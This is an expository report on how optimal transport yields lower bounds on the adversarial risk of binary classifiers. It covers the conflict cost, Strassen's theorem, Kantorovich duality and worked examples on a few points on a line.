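# Optimal transport and the limits of adversarially robust classification

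## What are adversarial risk and optimal transport?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs, such as images or emails, into classes. Adversarially robust classification studies classifiers when an attacker may alter each input slightly before the classifier sees it. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution of mass into another. It can be used to measure the error that no improvement in training can remove, given how the data are distributed and how far the attacker may move them.

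### Attacks and budgets

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that a classifier labels correctly until someone applies a small, carefully chosen change to it. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, point out that people working on spam filters had met the same problem much earlier. These attacks happen at test time, after training. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), the attacker receives an input and its label, replaces the input with any point in an allowed neighbourhood, and passes the result to the classifier, which must still recover the label. The theory assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited computing time.

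The neighbourhood is usually a ball, so an attacker with budget ε may replace x by any x′ within distance ε of x. Most papers measure distance with the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so a small ℓ∞ budget permits a small change in every coordinate at once.

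A digital image typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to bring the values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 steps on the original scale. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and changing all of them by the full 8 steps moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, so a budget means little unless its norm is stated.

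Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, want the set of allowed changes to capture which images look alike to a person. They use the ℓ∞ ball as a workable approximation and note that better notions of similarity remain to be found. The approximation is rough, since sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks but can move it far outside a ball of radius 8/255 around the original.

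### Risk with and without an attacker

Suppose there are two equally likely classes, 0 and 1, and let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of inputs within them. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average, the risk, is the error rate. Even without an attacker, the lowest possible risk may be above zero, because the same input can occur in both classes. The risk is lowest when the classifier assigns each input to the class under which that input is more probable, and this minimum is called the Bayes risk.

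Adversarial risk is the same average with the attacker's move put inside it. For a classifier h,

R_ε(h) = E [ max over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{h(x′) ≠ y} ],

where the expectation runs over inputs x with their labels y, d is the distance, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. An input thus counts as an error as soon as a single point within the budget receives the wrong label. Mądry and colleagues treat robust training as a minimisation wrapped around this maximisation. Practical attacks, such as taking repeated steps along the gradient of the loss and projecting back into the ball, are attempts to solve the inner problem. They may fail to find a harmful point that exists, so the error measured under a particular attack can only understate the adversarial risk of the model.

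Mądry and colleagues minimise over the parameters of a neural network. The optimal adversarial risk, R*, is instead the smallest value of R_ε(h) over all measurable classifiers (measurability is a technical condition that ensures the probabilities exist). R* therefore depends only on the two distributions, the distance and the budget, not on any architecture or training method. Pydi and Jog (2019) note in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that R* equals the Bayes risk at ε = 0. R* cannot fall as ε grows, and it never exceeds 1/2, because a classifier that gives every input the same label errs on exactly one of the two classes whatever the attacker does.

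An example on the number line shows how far R* can be from the Bayes risk. Class 0 inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and every class 1 input is exactly at 0. Without an attacker, a classifier that labels the point 0 as class 1 and everything else as class 0 has zero error. Now suppose an attacker has a budget ε of at most 1/2. Any classifier then falls into one of two cases.

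- Somewhere between −ε and ε it assigns label 0. The attacker moves every class-1 input there, and half of all inputs become errors.
- It assigns label 1 to the whole stretch from −ε to ε. The attacker can then push every class-0 input that starts at or below 2ε into that stretch. These make up a share 2ε of class 0, and so a share ε of all inputs.

The better case has an adversarial risk of ε, and the rule that assigns label 1 on the stretch and label 0 elsewhere attains it. So R* = ε, although the Bayes risk is 0. With ε = 0.1, an adversary can make any classifier err on at least one input in ten.

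### Whose label counts

The definition of adversarial risk above compares the prediction at x′ with y, the input's label before the attack. The rest of this report uses this convention, but there is a serious alternative. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classify the definitions in the literature by what the prediction at x′ has to match. Under the original-label convention, which they call "corrupted instance" and Gourdeau and colleagues call "constant in the ball", the prediction has to match the true label of x. Under the own-label convention ("error region", or "exact in the ball"), the prediction has to match the true label of x′. Some authors consider only whether the prediction changes, regardless of the true label.

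Both groups prefer the own-label convention, for a good reason. If a function c gives the true label of every point, it ought to count as a perfect classifier, and under the own-label convention it does, with zero risk at every budget. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) adopts a definition with the same property. Under the original-label convention, c can have the maximum risk. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the label of a string of bits records whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits flips the label, so an attacker who may change a single bit can raise the risk of the correct function to 1. A constant guess does better, since it is wrong half of the time on uniformly random strings. More generally, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023)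 states that once the budget covers the whole space, the best classifier is constant under the original-label convention but is still the true labelling under the own-label convention.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, however, that nobody has labels for the perturbed points, so the own-label risk usually cannot be measured. This risk also assumes that every point has one true label, whereas Pydi and Jog's model allows the same input to occur in either class. It is also useless for finding a limit, because its minimum over all classifiers is zero by construction.

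The two conventions agree whenever the budget is too small to change any true label, which is what people mean when they call an attack imperceptible. Beyond that range, the formula does not distinguish between two possible reasons for a positive R*. The classes may be hard to separate under small changes, or the budget may be large enough for the attacker to turn a genuine example of one class into a genuine example of the other.

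### Couplings, costs and prices

Optimal transport starts from two distributions p₀ and p₁ of equal total mass, and a cost c(x, y) for moving one unit of mass from x to y. A coupling is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) whose first coordinate follows p₀ and whose second follows p₁. It serves as a transport plan, specifying how much of the mass at each x goes to each y. The plan may split the mass at a single point among several destinations, and for some pairs of distributions it must. The transport cost is the smallest average of c(x, y) that any coupling achieves.

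There is a second way to compute the same number. Imagine a haulier who buys mass at x for a price f(x) and sells it at y for a price g(y). The owner of the mass accepts the offer only if the haulier's margin never exceeds the cost of doing the carrying oneself, which means g(y) − f(x) ≤ c(x, y) for every x and y. Functions f and g that meet this condition are potentials. Kantorovich duality states that the best total margin the haulier can obtain equals the lowest transport cost:

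min over couplings of E[c(X, Y)] = max over potentials of E[g(Y)] − E[f(X)],

with X distributed as p₀ and Y as p₁. (In full generality the two sides are an infimum and a supremum.) Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, writes the condition as a sum, f + g ≤ c, which amounts to flipping the sign of f.

One half of the theorem follows from averaging the condition g(y) − f(x) ≤ c(x, y) over any plan, which shows that the margin from any potentials satisfying it is at most the plan's cost. The more substantial half is that the largest possible margin and the lowest possible cost are equal. In practice, finding a plan and a pair of potentials with the same value proves that both are optimal.

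When the cost is a distance d raised to a power p ≥ 1, the p-th root of the transport cost is the p-Wasserstein distance,

W_p(p₀, p₁) = ( min over couplings of E[d(X, Y)^p] )^(1/p).

Larger values of p give more weight to the longest journeys. In the limit, W∞ measures the longest journey instead of an average. It is the smallest distance r for which some coupling turns p₀ into p₁ while moving zero mass further than r. Pydi and Jog calculate these distances for the earlier example, where one class is spread evenly over [0, 1] and the other is a point mass at 0. All the mass has to go to 0, so there is only one plan, and W_p = (1/(p + 1))^(1/p). That gives 0.5 for p = 1, about 0.58 for p = 2, and 1 for W∞, the length of the longest journey.

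The W∞ distance matches the attacker described above, whose budget applies to each input separately. Pydi and Jog prove that a classifier's adversarial risk equals its worst expected loss when the attacker may replace each class distribution with any other within W∞ distance ε. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) has the corresponding result for distances that come from a norm. A limit on W₁ would be looser, since it constrains only the average distance moved. An attacker under that limit could leave most inputs alone and move a few of them far, so it is at least as dangerous at the same ε.

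### Total variation and the two-bar histogram

The simplest cost of all charges 1 whenever x and y differ and 0 when they coincide. The resulting transport cost is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. It also equals the largest difference p₁(A) − p₀(A) over all sets A of inputs. (Some texts, Peyré's among them, use a total variation norm that is twice as large.)

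Take a histogram with two bars. Class 0 has 0.7 of its mass in the left bar and 0.3 in the right; class 1 has 0.4 in the left and 0.6 in the right. Let t be the mass that a coupling keeps in the left bar. The four entries of the plan then follow from the totals, and the mass that changes bars comes to 1.1 − 2t. Keeping as much as possible in place is clearly best, and t can be no larger than 0.4, because class 1 has only that much on the left. The best plan is this one:

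| | To left bar of class 1 (0.4) | To right bar of class 1 (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| From left bar of class 0 (0.7) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| From right bar of class 0 (0.3) | 0 | 0.3 |

The overlap of the two histograms, 0.4 on the left and 0.3 on the right, stays in place. Only the surplus of 0.3 moves, so the total variation distance is 0.3. Pairing the classes independently would move 0.54. Peyré proves that for arbitrary distributions, too, the common part stays in place and the leftovers must move because they share no location.

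Duality confirms that the minimum transport cost is 0.3. Let f and g both equal 1 on the right bar and 0 on the left. They satisfy the condition on prices, and their margin is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which equals the cost of the plan. These potentials also define a classifier that assigns class 1 to the right bar and class 0 to the left. Its error is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35, the lowest possible. For any two equally likely classes, the Bayes risk is (1 − total variation)/2. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that a set A that maximizes p₁(A) − p₀(A) is an optimal test for telling the classes apart.

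Total variation ignores the distance between points. Between the point mass at 0 and the uniform distribution on [0, 1], it equals 1, its maximum, and it would still equal 1 if the interval shrank to [0, 0.001]. This value is right when there is no attacker, since the classes remain perfectly separable, but wrong when an attacker can make nearby points coincide. Changing the cost assigned to each pair of points fixes this. The resulting transport cost determines the lowest error any classifier can achieve when an attacker may move every input by up to ε.

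## How does the lowest possible adversarial risk become a transport cost?

The cost that fits this attacker is 0 for a pair of points that the attacker can move to the same place, and 1 for every other pair. Two points of different classes are in conflict if the attacker can bring them together in this way. With a budget of ε for each point, that is possible when they lie at most 2ε apart, so the cost is

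c_ε(x, y) = 1 if d(x, y) > 2ε, and 0 otherwise.

The resulting transport cost is the conflict cost,

D_ε(p₀, p₁) = min over couplings of P( d(X, Y) > 2ε ),

the smallest share of mass that a coupling of the two classes must leave in pairs further apart than 2ε. For two equally likely classes,

R* = ½ (1 − D_ε).

At ε = 0 every pair of distinct points costs 1, so D₀ is the total variation distance and the formula gives the Bayes risk. (Classes of unequal frequency need a version of transport in which some mass stays unpaired.)

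Bhagoji and colleagues published the identity in September 2019, in a form that covers more general attackers. Pydi and Jog followed in December 2019 with the version above and a proof they describe as new and simpler. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020 and published a journal version in September 2021.

### Why a conflict costs an error

Suppose that x belongs to class 0, y belongs to class 1, and the distance between them is at most 2ε. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so the attacker can move either input there. The classifier is fixed in advance, so it has to give the midpoint the same label whichever input it came from. If that label is 0, the attacker can cause an error by moving y there, and if it is 1, by moving x there. Every classifier therefore fails under attack on at least one of the two inputs, even if they never arrive together.

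If x and y are more than 2ε apart, then by the triangle inequality no point is within ε of both. A classifier can then label the whole ball around x as class 0 and the whole ball around y as class 1. The threshold is twice the budget because the attacker can move inputs of both classes.

To pass from pairs to distributions, let e₀(x) equal 1 if the attacker can make a classifier h err on the class-0 input x, and 0 otherwise. Define e₁(y) in the same way for class 1. Then for every pair

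e₀(x) + e₁(y) ≥ 1 − c_ε(x, y).

For a pair in conflict the right side is 1, and at least one of the inputs is an error. For any other pair the right side is 0 and there is nothing to prove. Now average both sides over the pairs (X, Y) of any coupling. Since X follows p₀ and Y follows p₁, the left side becomes the error rate in class 0 plus the error rate in class 1, which is twice the adversarial risk. Therefore

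R_ε(h) ≥ ½ (1 − P( d(X, Y) > 2ε )).

This inequality holds for every classifier and every coupling, so any coupling gives a lower bound on the risk, and the best one gives R* ≥ ½ (1 − D_ε). Bhagoji and colleagues note that the bound also applies when h is restricted to a family such as the linear classifiers, although the family may not contain a classifier that reaches it.

### Six points on a line

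A small dataset shows why the bound depends on how points are paired, not just on how many have a conflict. Class A has points at 0, 3 and 8, class B has points at 1.5, 11 and 14, and each point has a sixth of the total mass.

At ε = 1, two points of different classes are in conflict if they are at most 2 apart. The only conflicts are between the point at 1.5 and the points at 0 and 3. The point at 1.5 has only enough mass to pair with one of them, so every coupling leaves at least two thirds of the mass in pairs more than 2 apart. Hence D_ε = 2/3 and R* = ½ (1 − 2/3) = 1/6. A classifier that assigns class A to everything below 9.5 and class B to everything above it achieves this risk, since it fails only on the point at 1.5.

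At ε = 1.75 the threshold rises to 3.5, and 8 now conflicts with 11. Five of the six points then have a conflict. The best coupling pairs 3 with 1.5 and 8 with 11, which leaves 0 to pair with 14. So D_ε = 1/3 and R* = 1/3, or two errors in six.

The same calculation for all budgets gives a staircase:

| Budget ε | Most conflicting pairs with no point in common | R* |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
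| from 0.75 to just under 1.5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| from 1.5 to just under 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 or more | 3 | 1/2 |

New conflicts do not always raise the risk. At ε = 3, for instance, 8 comes into conflict with 14, but 8 is also the only possible partner for 11, and it can be paired with only one of them. The risk stays the same until ε = 4, when 3 comes into conflict with 11 and can be paired with it, leaving 8 to pair with 14.

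When each class has n equally weighted points, at least one of the best couplings is a one-to-one pairing. Pydi and Jog use this standard fact in their calculations on image datasets. If the best pairing contains m conflicting pairs, then D_ε = 1 − m/n and R* = m/(2n), or exactly m errors among the 2n points.

Both sides of this equation have names in graph theory. Let each point be a node and each conflict a line between two nodes. A matching is a set of lines that share no nodes, and the largest matching has m lines. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that touches every line. The points on which a classifier fails under attack always form a vertex cover, since every conflict contains at least one of them. Conversely, the points outside any vertex cover have no conflicts among themselves, so a classifier can label the full ball around each of them correctly and make errors only on points in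 the cover. The fewest possible errors therefore equal the size of the smallest vertex cover. At ε = 1 that cover is the single point 1.5, and at ε = 1.75 it can be 1.5 together with either 8 or 11.

The smallest vertex cover and the largest matching have the same size in any graph whose edges all run between two groups of nodes. This is the König–Egerváry theorem, and Bhagoji and colleagues remark that their result is essentially the same theorem when the spaces are finite.

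### From Strassen's theorem to a classifier

For general distributions it remains to show that some classifier comes as close as one likes to the lower bound. Pydi and Jog obtain one from a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965, which expresses the conflict cost through sets instead of couplings:

D_ε(p₀, p₁) = max over closed sets T of p₁(T) − p₀(T^{2ε}),

where T^{2ε} contains every point within distance 2ε of T. (In general the maximum is a supremum, a value that the sets may only approach.) One direction is a matter of counting. All the class-1 mass in T needs partners from class 0, and any partner in conflict with it lies in T^{2ε}. If class 0 has too little mass there, the shortfall has to travel further than 2ε. With T = {11, 14} in the six-point example, class B has 2/3 of its mass in T. At ε = 1.75 the only class-A point within 3.5 of T is 8, so the shortfall is 2/3 − 1/3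 = 1/3, which is the full conflict cost.

Kantorovich duality implies that some set always accounts for the full cost. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, presents Strassen's theorem as the special case of duality for costs that are either 0 or 1. Such costs never require prices other than 0 and 1. Since no journey costs more than 1, one may confine the potentials f and g to values between 0 and 1. Given a threshold t in that range, one can then round each price to 1 if it exceeds t and to 0 otherwise. For a pair in conflict, the condition on prices is g(y) ≤ f(x), so whenever g(y) exceeds t, f(x) does too, and the rounded prices still satisfy the condition. For any other pair, the rounded prices satisfy the condition automatically. The original margin is the average of the rounded margins over all thresholds, so at least one threshold gives a margin no smaller than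 the original. For that threshold, T is the set of points where the rounded g equals 1.

Suppose a classifier assigns label 1 to points in a closed set S and label 0 to all other points. Two sets derived from S determine the classifier's adversarial risk.

- The expansion S^{⊕ε} contains every point within ε of S. The attacker can make a class-0 input into an error exactly when it lies in this set.
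- The contraction S^{⊖ε} contains every point whose whole ball of radius ε lies inside S. A class-1 input keeps its correct label under every attack exactly when it lies in this set.

The adversarial risk is therefore

R_ε = ½ [ 1 − ( p₁(S^{⊖ε}) − p₀(S^{⊕ε}) ) ].

Strassen's formula contains a set and its expansion by 2ε, whereas this one contains a set contracted by ε and the same set expanded by ε. But Pydi and Jog show that the differences in the two formulas have the same largest value.

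For any set T, let S = T^{⊕ε}, so that the classifier assigns label 1 to everything within ε of T. The ε-ball around each point of T lies inside S, so T is contained in S^{⊖ε}. Expanding S by another ε gives T^{2ε}. Therefore p₁(S^{⊖ε}) − p₀(S^{⊕ε}) is at least p₁(T) − p₀(T^{2ε}). If T attains the conflict cost, this classifier's risk is at most ½ (1 − D_ε), as the proof requires. T is in effect the set of class-1 inputs to protect, and the classifier protects them by assigning label 1 to every point the attacker could move them to.

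The proof of the opposite direction starts from the region S of any classifier and sets T = S^{⊖ε}. Expanding T by ε gives a subset of S, but not always all of S. For example, a square in the plane ends up with rounded corners. Expanding by ε again gives a set within S^{⊕ε}, so p₁(T) − p₀(T^{2ε}) is at least as large as the classifier's difference, p₁(S^{⊖ε}) − p₀(S^{⊕ε}). No classifier can therefore have a lower adversarial risk than the value from Strassen's formula, which confirms the lower bound from the midpoint argument.

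In the six-point example at ε = 1.75, T = {11, 14} gives the region from 9.25 to 15.75. This region leads to two errors, because the attacker can push the class-A point at 8 into it and the class-B point at 1.5 lies outside it. The other four points are safe.

Pydi and Jog state their theorem for classifiers whose label-1 region is closed, while Bhagoji and colleagues allow every measurable region. Both arrive at the same minimum, so requiring closed regions does not change it. Expansions of more complicated sets may not be measurable, but this does not affect the argument here.

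### Turning classifiers into potentials

Bhagoji and colleagues connect the problem to duality directly. Let N(x) be the set of points the attacker can move x to. They construct a degraded classifier from a classifier h. The degraded classifier gives x a label only if h gives that label to every point of N(x), and otherwise returns a symbol for failure. Under attack, h is correct on x exactly when the degraded classifier returns the true label of x.

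In the notation used here, the corresponding potentials are

- f(x) = 0 if the degraded classifier gives x the label 0, and f(x) = 1 otherwise;
- g(y) = 1 if the degraded classifier gives y the label 1, and g(y) = 0 otherwise.

These potentials could violate the condition g(y) − f(x) ≤ c(x, y) only if g(y) = 1, f(x) = 0 and c(x, y) = 0. Then h would assign label 1 throughout N(y) and label 0 throughout N(x), which is impossible because the two sets share a point. Every classifier therefore yields a valid pair of potentials. Their margin is the share of class 1 that h classifies correctly under attack minus the share of class 0 that it misclassifies under attack, which equals 1 − 2R_ε(h). A lower adversarial risk therefore gives a larger margin, and by duality no margin exceeds the transport cost.

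To find potentials that reach the transport cost, Bhagoji and colleagues follow chains through an optimal coupling. At ε = 1.75 the coupling described above pairs 0 with 14, 3 with 1.5, and 8 with 11. The chain starts at 0, the class-A point that does not conflict with its partner. It conflicts with 1.5, whose partner is 3. Since 3 conflicts with no other point, the chain stops with 0 and 3 from class A and 1.5 from class B. Setting f to 0 at points 0 and 3 and to 1 at 8, and g to 0 at 1.5 and to 1 at 11 and 14, gives a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. This equals D_ε, so the potentials are optimal, and the corresponding classifier errs on 8 and 1.5.

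Such a chain can never arrive at 14, the class-B point whose partner is out of reach. If it did, re-pairing the points along the chain would give one more conflicting pair, so the coupling would not have been optimal. The general proof replaces this re-pairing with cyclical monotonicity, the property of optimal couplings that no reshuffling of partners around a finite loop lowers the cost.

### Attackers without a midpoint

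The rule that conflicts begin at a distance of 2ε holds only when midpoints exist. Suppose inputs can only be whole numbers, class 0 always has input 0, class 1 always has input 1, and ε = 1/2. The attacker cannot move either point, because the nearest other whole number is a full unit away, so a classifier can separate the classes without error. But the two points are exactly 2ε apart, so the distance rule wrongly predicts a conflict and gives R* = 1/2.

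The cost that Bhagoji and colleagues use avoids the problem because it equals 0 if N(x) and N(y) share a point and 1 otherwise. In the whole-number example, {0} and {1} are disjoint, so the cost is 1 and R* is correctly 0. In Euclidean space with balls of radius ε, their cost agrees with c_ε. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, instead assume a midpoint property when they study the contest between attacker and classifier in general metric spaces.

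When midpoints are missing, the distance rule still finds every true conflict, because two points with a common reachable location are at most 2ε apart, but it may also include pairs that have no such location. The value ½ (1 − D_ε) can then exceed R*, so it no longer serves as a lower bound.

The more general cost also covers attacks that no distance describes well. Suppose a spammer can add up to k words to an email but cannot delete any, and the filter's decision depends only on which words occur. Two emails are in conflict if each lacks at most k of the words in the other, because the spammer can then extend both to the same combined list. Bhagoji and colleagues also allow the attacker's outputs to lie in a different space from the natural inputs. Their proof requires only that the sets N(x) are closed and nonempty and satisfy a mild continuity condition as x varies.

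### When no classifier beats guessing

R* reaches its maximum of 1/2 when D_ε = 0, which Pydi and Jog prove happens exactly when W∞(p₀, p₁) ≤ 2ε. If some coupling puts no mass on pairs further apart than 2ε, then D_ε = 0 by definition. The converse needs a limiting argument, because in principle every coupling might put some mass on such pairs even when that mass can be made arbitrarily small. Pydi and Jog rule this out by showing that a sequence of couplings for which this mass tends to 0 has a limit that puts no mass on those pairs.

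For distributions on a line that have densities, Pydi shows that D_ε = 0 exactly when corresponding quantiles of the two classes, such as their medians, never differ by more than 2ε. The same holds for the six points. Pairing them in order matches 0 with 1.5, 3 with 11, and 8 with 14. The largest distance is 8, so R* reaches 1/2 at ε = 4.

Pairing in order can be suboptimal at smaller budgets, however. At ε = 1.75 it produces only one conflicting pair, while the best coupling produces two by sending the mass at 0 to 14. Under c_ε, moving mass a distance of 14 costs no more than moving it 4, so concentrating the unavoidable distance in a few pairs lowers the total cost.

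At the other extreme, R* can be 0 only if the regions occupied by the two classes are at least 2ε apart, as Pydi and Jog (2022) point out. D_ε does not behave like an ordinary distance. For point masses at 0, 2ε and 4ε, the conflict cost is 0 between neighbours, which an attacker can confuse, but 1 between the first and last, which an attacker cannot.

### A weaker bound from Wasserstein distances

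The Wasserstein distance W_p is better known than D_ε, and Pydi and Jog derive a bound on R* from it. If d(x, y) exceeds 2ε, then (d(x, y)/2ε)^p exceeds 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. So c_ε(x, y) is never larger than (d(x, y)/2ε)^p. Averaging this over a coupling, which is Markov's inequality, and choosing the coupling that is best for W_p gives

R* ≥ ½ [ 1 − ( W_p(p₀, p₁) / 2ε )^p ].

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example, class 0 is uniform on [0, 1] and every class-1 input is at 0. With ε = 0.3, the only coupling matches all the class-0 mass with 0, and the mass between 0.6 and 1 is more than 2ε away, so D_ε = 0.4 and R* = 0.3, as before. Since W₁ = 0.5, the Wasserstein bound is only ½ (1 − 0.5/0.6), or about 0.083. It falls to about 0.037 at p = 2, and at p = 3 it is negative and therefore uninformative.

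This is because W_p counts the full distance that all the mass moves. Mass that is far from the other class adds at most its own weight to D_ε but can add much more to W_p. In the six-point example, the average distance moved under the best plan for W₁ is about 5.2. At ε = 1.75 this is larger than 2ε = 3.5, so the bound is again negative, although R* is 1/3. Pydi and Jog consider such bounds often too loose for practical use, so they study D_ε itself.

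### Moving points and moving distributions

For a general loss, letting an attacker move each input by at most ε is equivalent to letting the attacker shift each class distribution by at most ε in W∞ distance, provided that the attacker who moves inputs may randomise. Pydi and Jog prove this by turning each kind of attack into the other. If an attacker moves every input by at most ε, the inputs before and after the attack form a coupling in which no mass travels further than ε, so the new distribution is within the W∞ limit. Conversely, any new distribution within that limit has such a coupling with the original one. On receiving x, the attacker can draw x′ from the destinations that the coupling assigns to x. The classifier's expected loss depends only on the labels and the distribution of the moved inputs, so it is the same under both attacks.

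The equivalence fails if the limit applies to W₁ instead. In the example with ε = 0.3, suppose the attacker moves each class-0 input from x to x/2 and spreads the class-1 mass from 0 evenly over [0, 0.5]. The average distance moved is 0.25 for each class, which is within the limit. Both classes are now uniform on [0, 0.5], so every classifier errs on half of the inputs. An attacker who can move each input by at most 0.3 can't use this plan, because it moves a class-0 input at 1 by 0.5, and can force an error of only 0.3.

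More generally, in a normed space, an attacker limited by W₁ can force an error of 1/2 whenever W₁(p₀, p₁) ≤ 2ε, by moving both classes halfway along an optimal plan. An attacker who moves individual inputs needs the stricter condition W∞(p₀, p₁) ≤ 2ε. Pydi and Jog conclude that a lower bound on the risk under attacks on individual inputs remains valid against the stronger W₁ attacker, but an upper bound does not. A classifier with a proven adversarial risk of 0.3 in this example may be wrong half the time when the limit applies only to the average distance.

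## What does an optimal coupling say about worst-case perturbations?

A coupling that attains the conflict cost also describes an attack. Given a class-0 input x, the attacker draws a partner y for it from the coupling. If x and y are at most 2ε apart, they are a matched pair, and the attacker moves x to their midpoint. Otherwise, the attacker leaves x unchanged. The attacker treats class-1 inputs the same way, so both members of a matched pair end up at the same point, where any label is wrong for one of them.

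In the six-point example at ε = 1.75, the coupling pairs 3 with 1.5, 8 with 11, and 0 with 14. The attacker moves 3 and 1.5 to 2.25, moves 8 and 11 to 9.5, and leaves 0 and 14 alone. Class A is then at 0, 2.25 and 9.5, and class B is at 2.25, 9.5 and 14, so every classifier makes at least two errors on these six inputs. The attacker can ensure this without knowing anything about the classifier.

Any location within ε of both points would work as well as the midpoint. The attacker could move 8 and 11 to any shared location between 9.25 and 9.75, or leave 3 where it is and move 1.5 onto it.

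Sometimes the attacker has to randomise. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) gives an example that, for a budget of 1, amounts to the following. Class 0 has a third of its mass at each of −2, 0 and 2, and class 1 has half at each of −2 and 2. The attacker sends half of the mass at 0 to −1 and half to 1, and moves just enough class-1 mass inwards to match it. The two classes then coincide, so every classifier errs half of the time. If all the mass at a point had to move together, the classes could overlap in at most 5/6 of their mass, and the attacker could guarantee an error of only 5/12. Dohmatob proves that such splitting is unnecessary when both classes have densities.

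### From an attack back to a coupling

Bhagoji and colleagues also go in the other direction and build a coupling from an attack. Take any attack within the budget, and let p₀′ and p₁′ be the distributions of the two classes after it. Three steps lead from a class-0 input x to a class-1 input y:

1. The attack on class 0 takes x to x′.
2. A total-variation coupling of p₀′ and p₁′ takes x′ to y′, with y′ = x′ for as much of the mass as possible.
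3. The attack on class 1, run in reverse, takes y′ back to an input y that it could have come from.

Whenever x′ = y′, the original points x and y are both within ε of the same place, so they are at most 2ε apart. The only pairs that can be further apart are those in which step 2 moved mass, and their share is the total variation distance between p₀′ and p₁′. Hence D_ε is at most this distance, whatever the attack. The midpoint attack reaches equality, because it makes a share 1 − D_ε of each class coincide. Therefore

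D_ε(p₀, p₁) = min over attacks within the budget of TV(p₀′, p₁′),

where TV is the total variation distance. An optimal attacker thus makes the two classes as hard to tell apart as the budget permits, and R* is the Bayes risk on the attacked data. Pydi and Jog state this in terms of distributions within W∞ distance ε of the original classes.

In the six-point example, the attack moves the point 3 to 2.25, the total-variation coupling leaves it there, and the reversed attack moves it to 1.5. The attack leaves the point 0 in place, and the total-variation coupling moves it to 14.

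### Bounds from simple attacks and rough couplings

It follows that any attack, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on R*, namely the Bayes risk on the data it produces. Dohmatob considers an attacker who shifts all of one class by a single vector and all of the other class by the opposite vector. Each shift can have length ε, so the classes can move by up to 2ε relative to each other:

R* ≥ ½ [ 1 − min over ‖v‖ ≤ 2ε of TV(p₀, p₁ + v) ].

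He connects such shifts with universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small vectors that make a network err on many inputs. The bound can be weak when different inputs need to move in different directions. At ε = 1.75 in the six-point example, shifting class B by 1.5 puts 1.5 onto 3, and shifting it by −3 puts 11 onto 8, but no permitted shift makes two pairs coincide, so the bound is 1/6, half the true value.

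Rough couplings are useful too. Suppose the classes have centres μ₀ and μ₁ a distance Δ apart, and at most a share α(t) of each class lies further than t from its centre. If x and y are more than 2ε apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is further than ε − Δ/2 from its own centre. So in any coupling, even one that draws partners independently, at most a share 2α(ε − Δ/2) of the pairs are too far apart to match. For ε ≥ Δ/2 this gives

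R* ≥ ½ − α(ε − Δ/2).

Dohmatob's published version needs twice the budget for the same guarantee, because he counts two points as matched only when they are at most ε apart. He has a similar bound for data where only the mean squared distance from the centre is known. If that mean is at most s² in both classes, the same correction gives R* ≥ ½ [1 − s²/(ε − Δ/2)²] for ε > Δ/2.

Dohmatob's bounds apply even to a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary inputs, whereas many earlier results he reviews derive vulnerability to attack from such errors. But his bounds can be very conservative. Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker faces two Gaussian classes with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation σ. With the standard estimate of Gaussian tails that Dohmatob uses, the tail bound reaches 0.4 only when ε is about Δ/2 + 4.7σ. Yet R* is already 1/2 at ε = Δ/2, because each class is a shifted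 copy of the other and the attacker can make them identical. The tail bound is most useful when little is known about the classes except how far they spread.

### Which errors are unavoidable

An optimal coupling also limits where an optimal classifier can fail. As before, e₀(x) and e₁(y) are 1 for inputs where the attacker can make the classifier err and 0 for the rest, and every pair satisfies e₀(x) + e₁(y) ≥ 1 − c_ε(x, y). Averaged over an optimal coupling, the right side is 1 − D_ε. The left side averages to twice the classifier's adversarial risk, which for an optimal classifier is also 1 − D_ε. Since the left side is never smaller than the right and their averages are equal, the two sides must be equal on almost every pair. The attacker can therefore make an optimal classifier err on exactly one member of each matched pair and neither member of an unmatched pair.

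The argument also covers nearly optimal classifiers. If a classifier's adversarial risk exceeds R* by δ, the two sides differ by 2δ on average. Any nonzero difference is at least 1, so the pattern fails on at most a fraction 2δ of the pairs.

Every optimal classifier has to fit every optimal coupling in this way, and there are usually several. At ε = 1.75, the point 1.5 can be paired with 0 instead of 3, which leaves 3 to pair with 14. The points 0, 3 and 14 are each unmatched in at least one optimal coupling, so no optimal classifier loses any of them. Since 1.5 conflicts with 0, every optimal classifier loses 1.5. It also loses either 8 or 11, but not both. A classifier that assigns class A below a threshold and class B above it loses 8 if the threshold is 9, and 11 if the threshold is 10.

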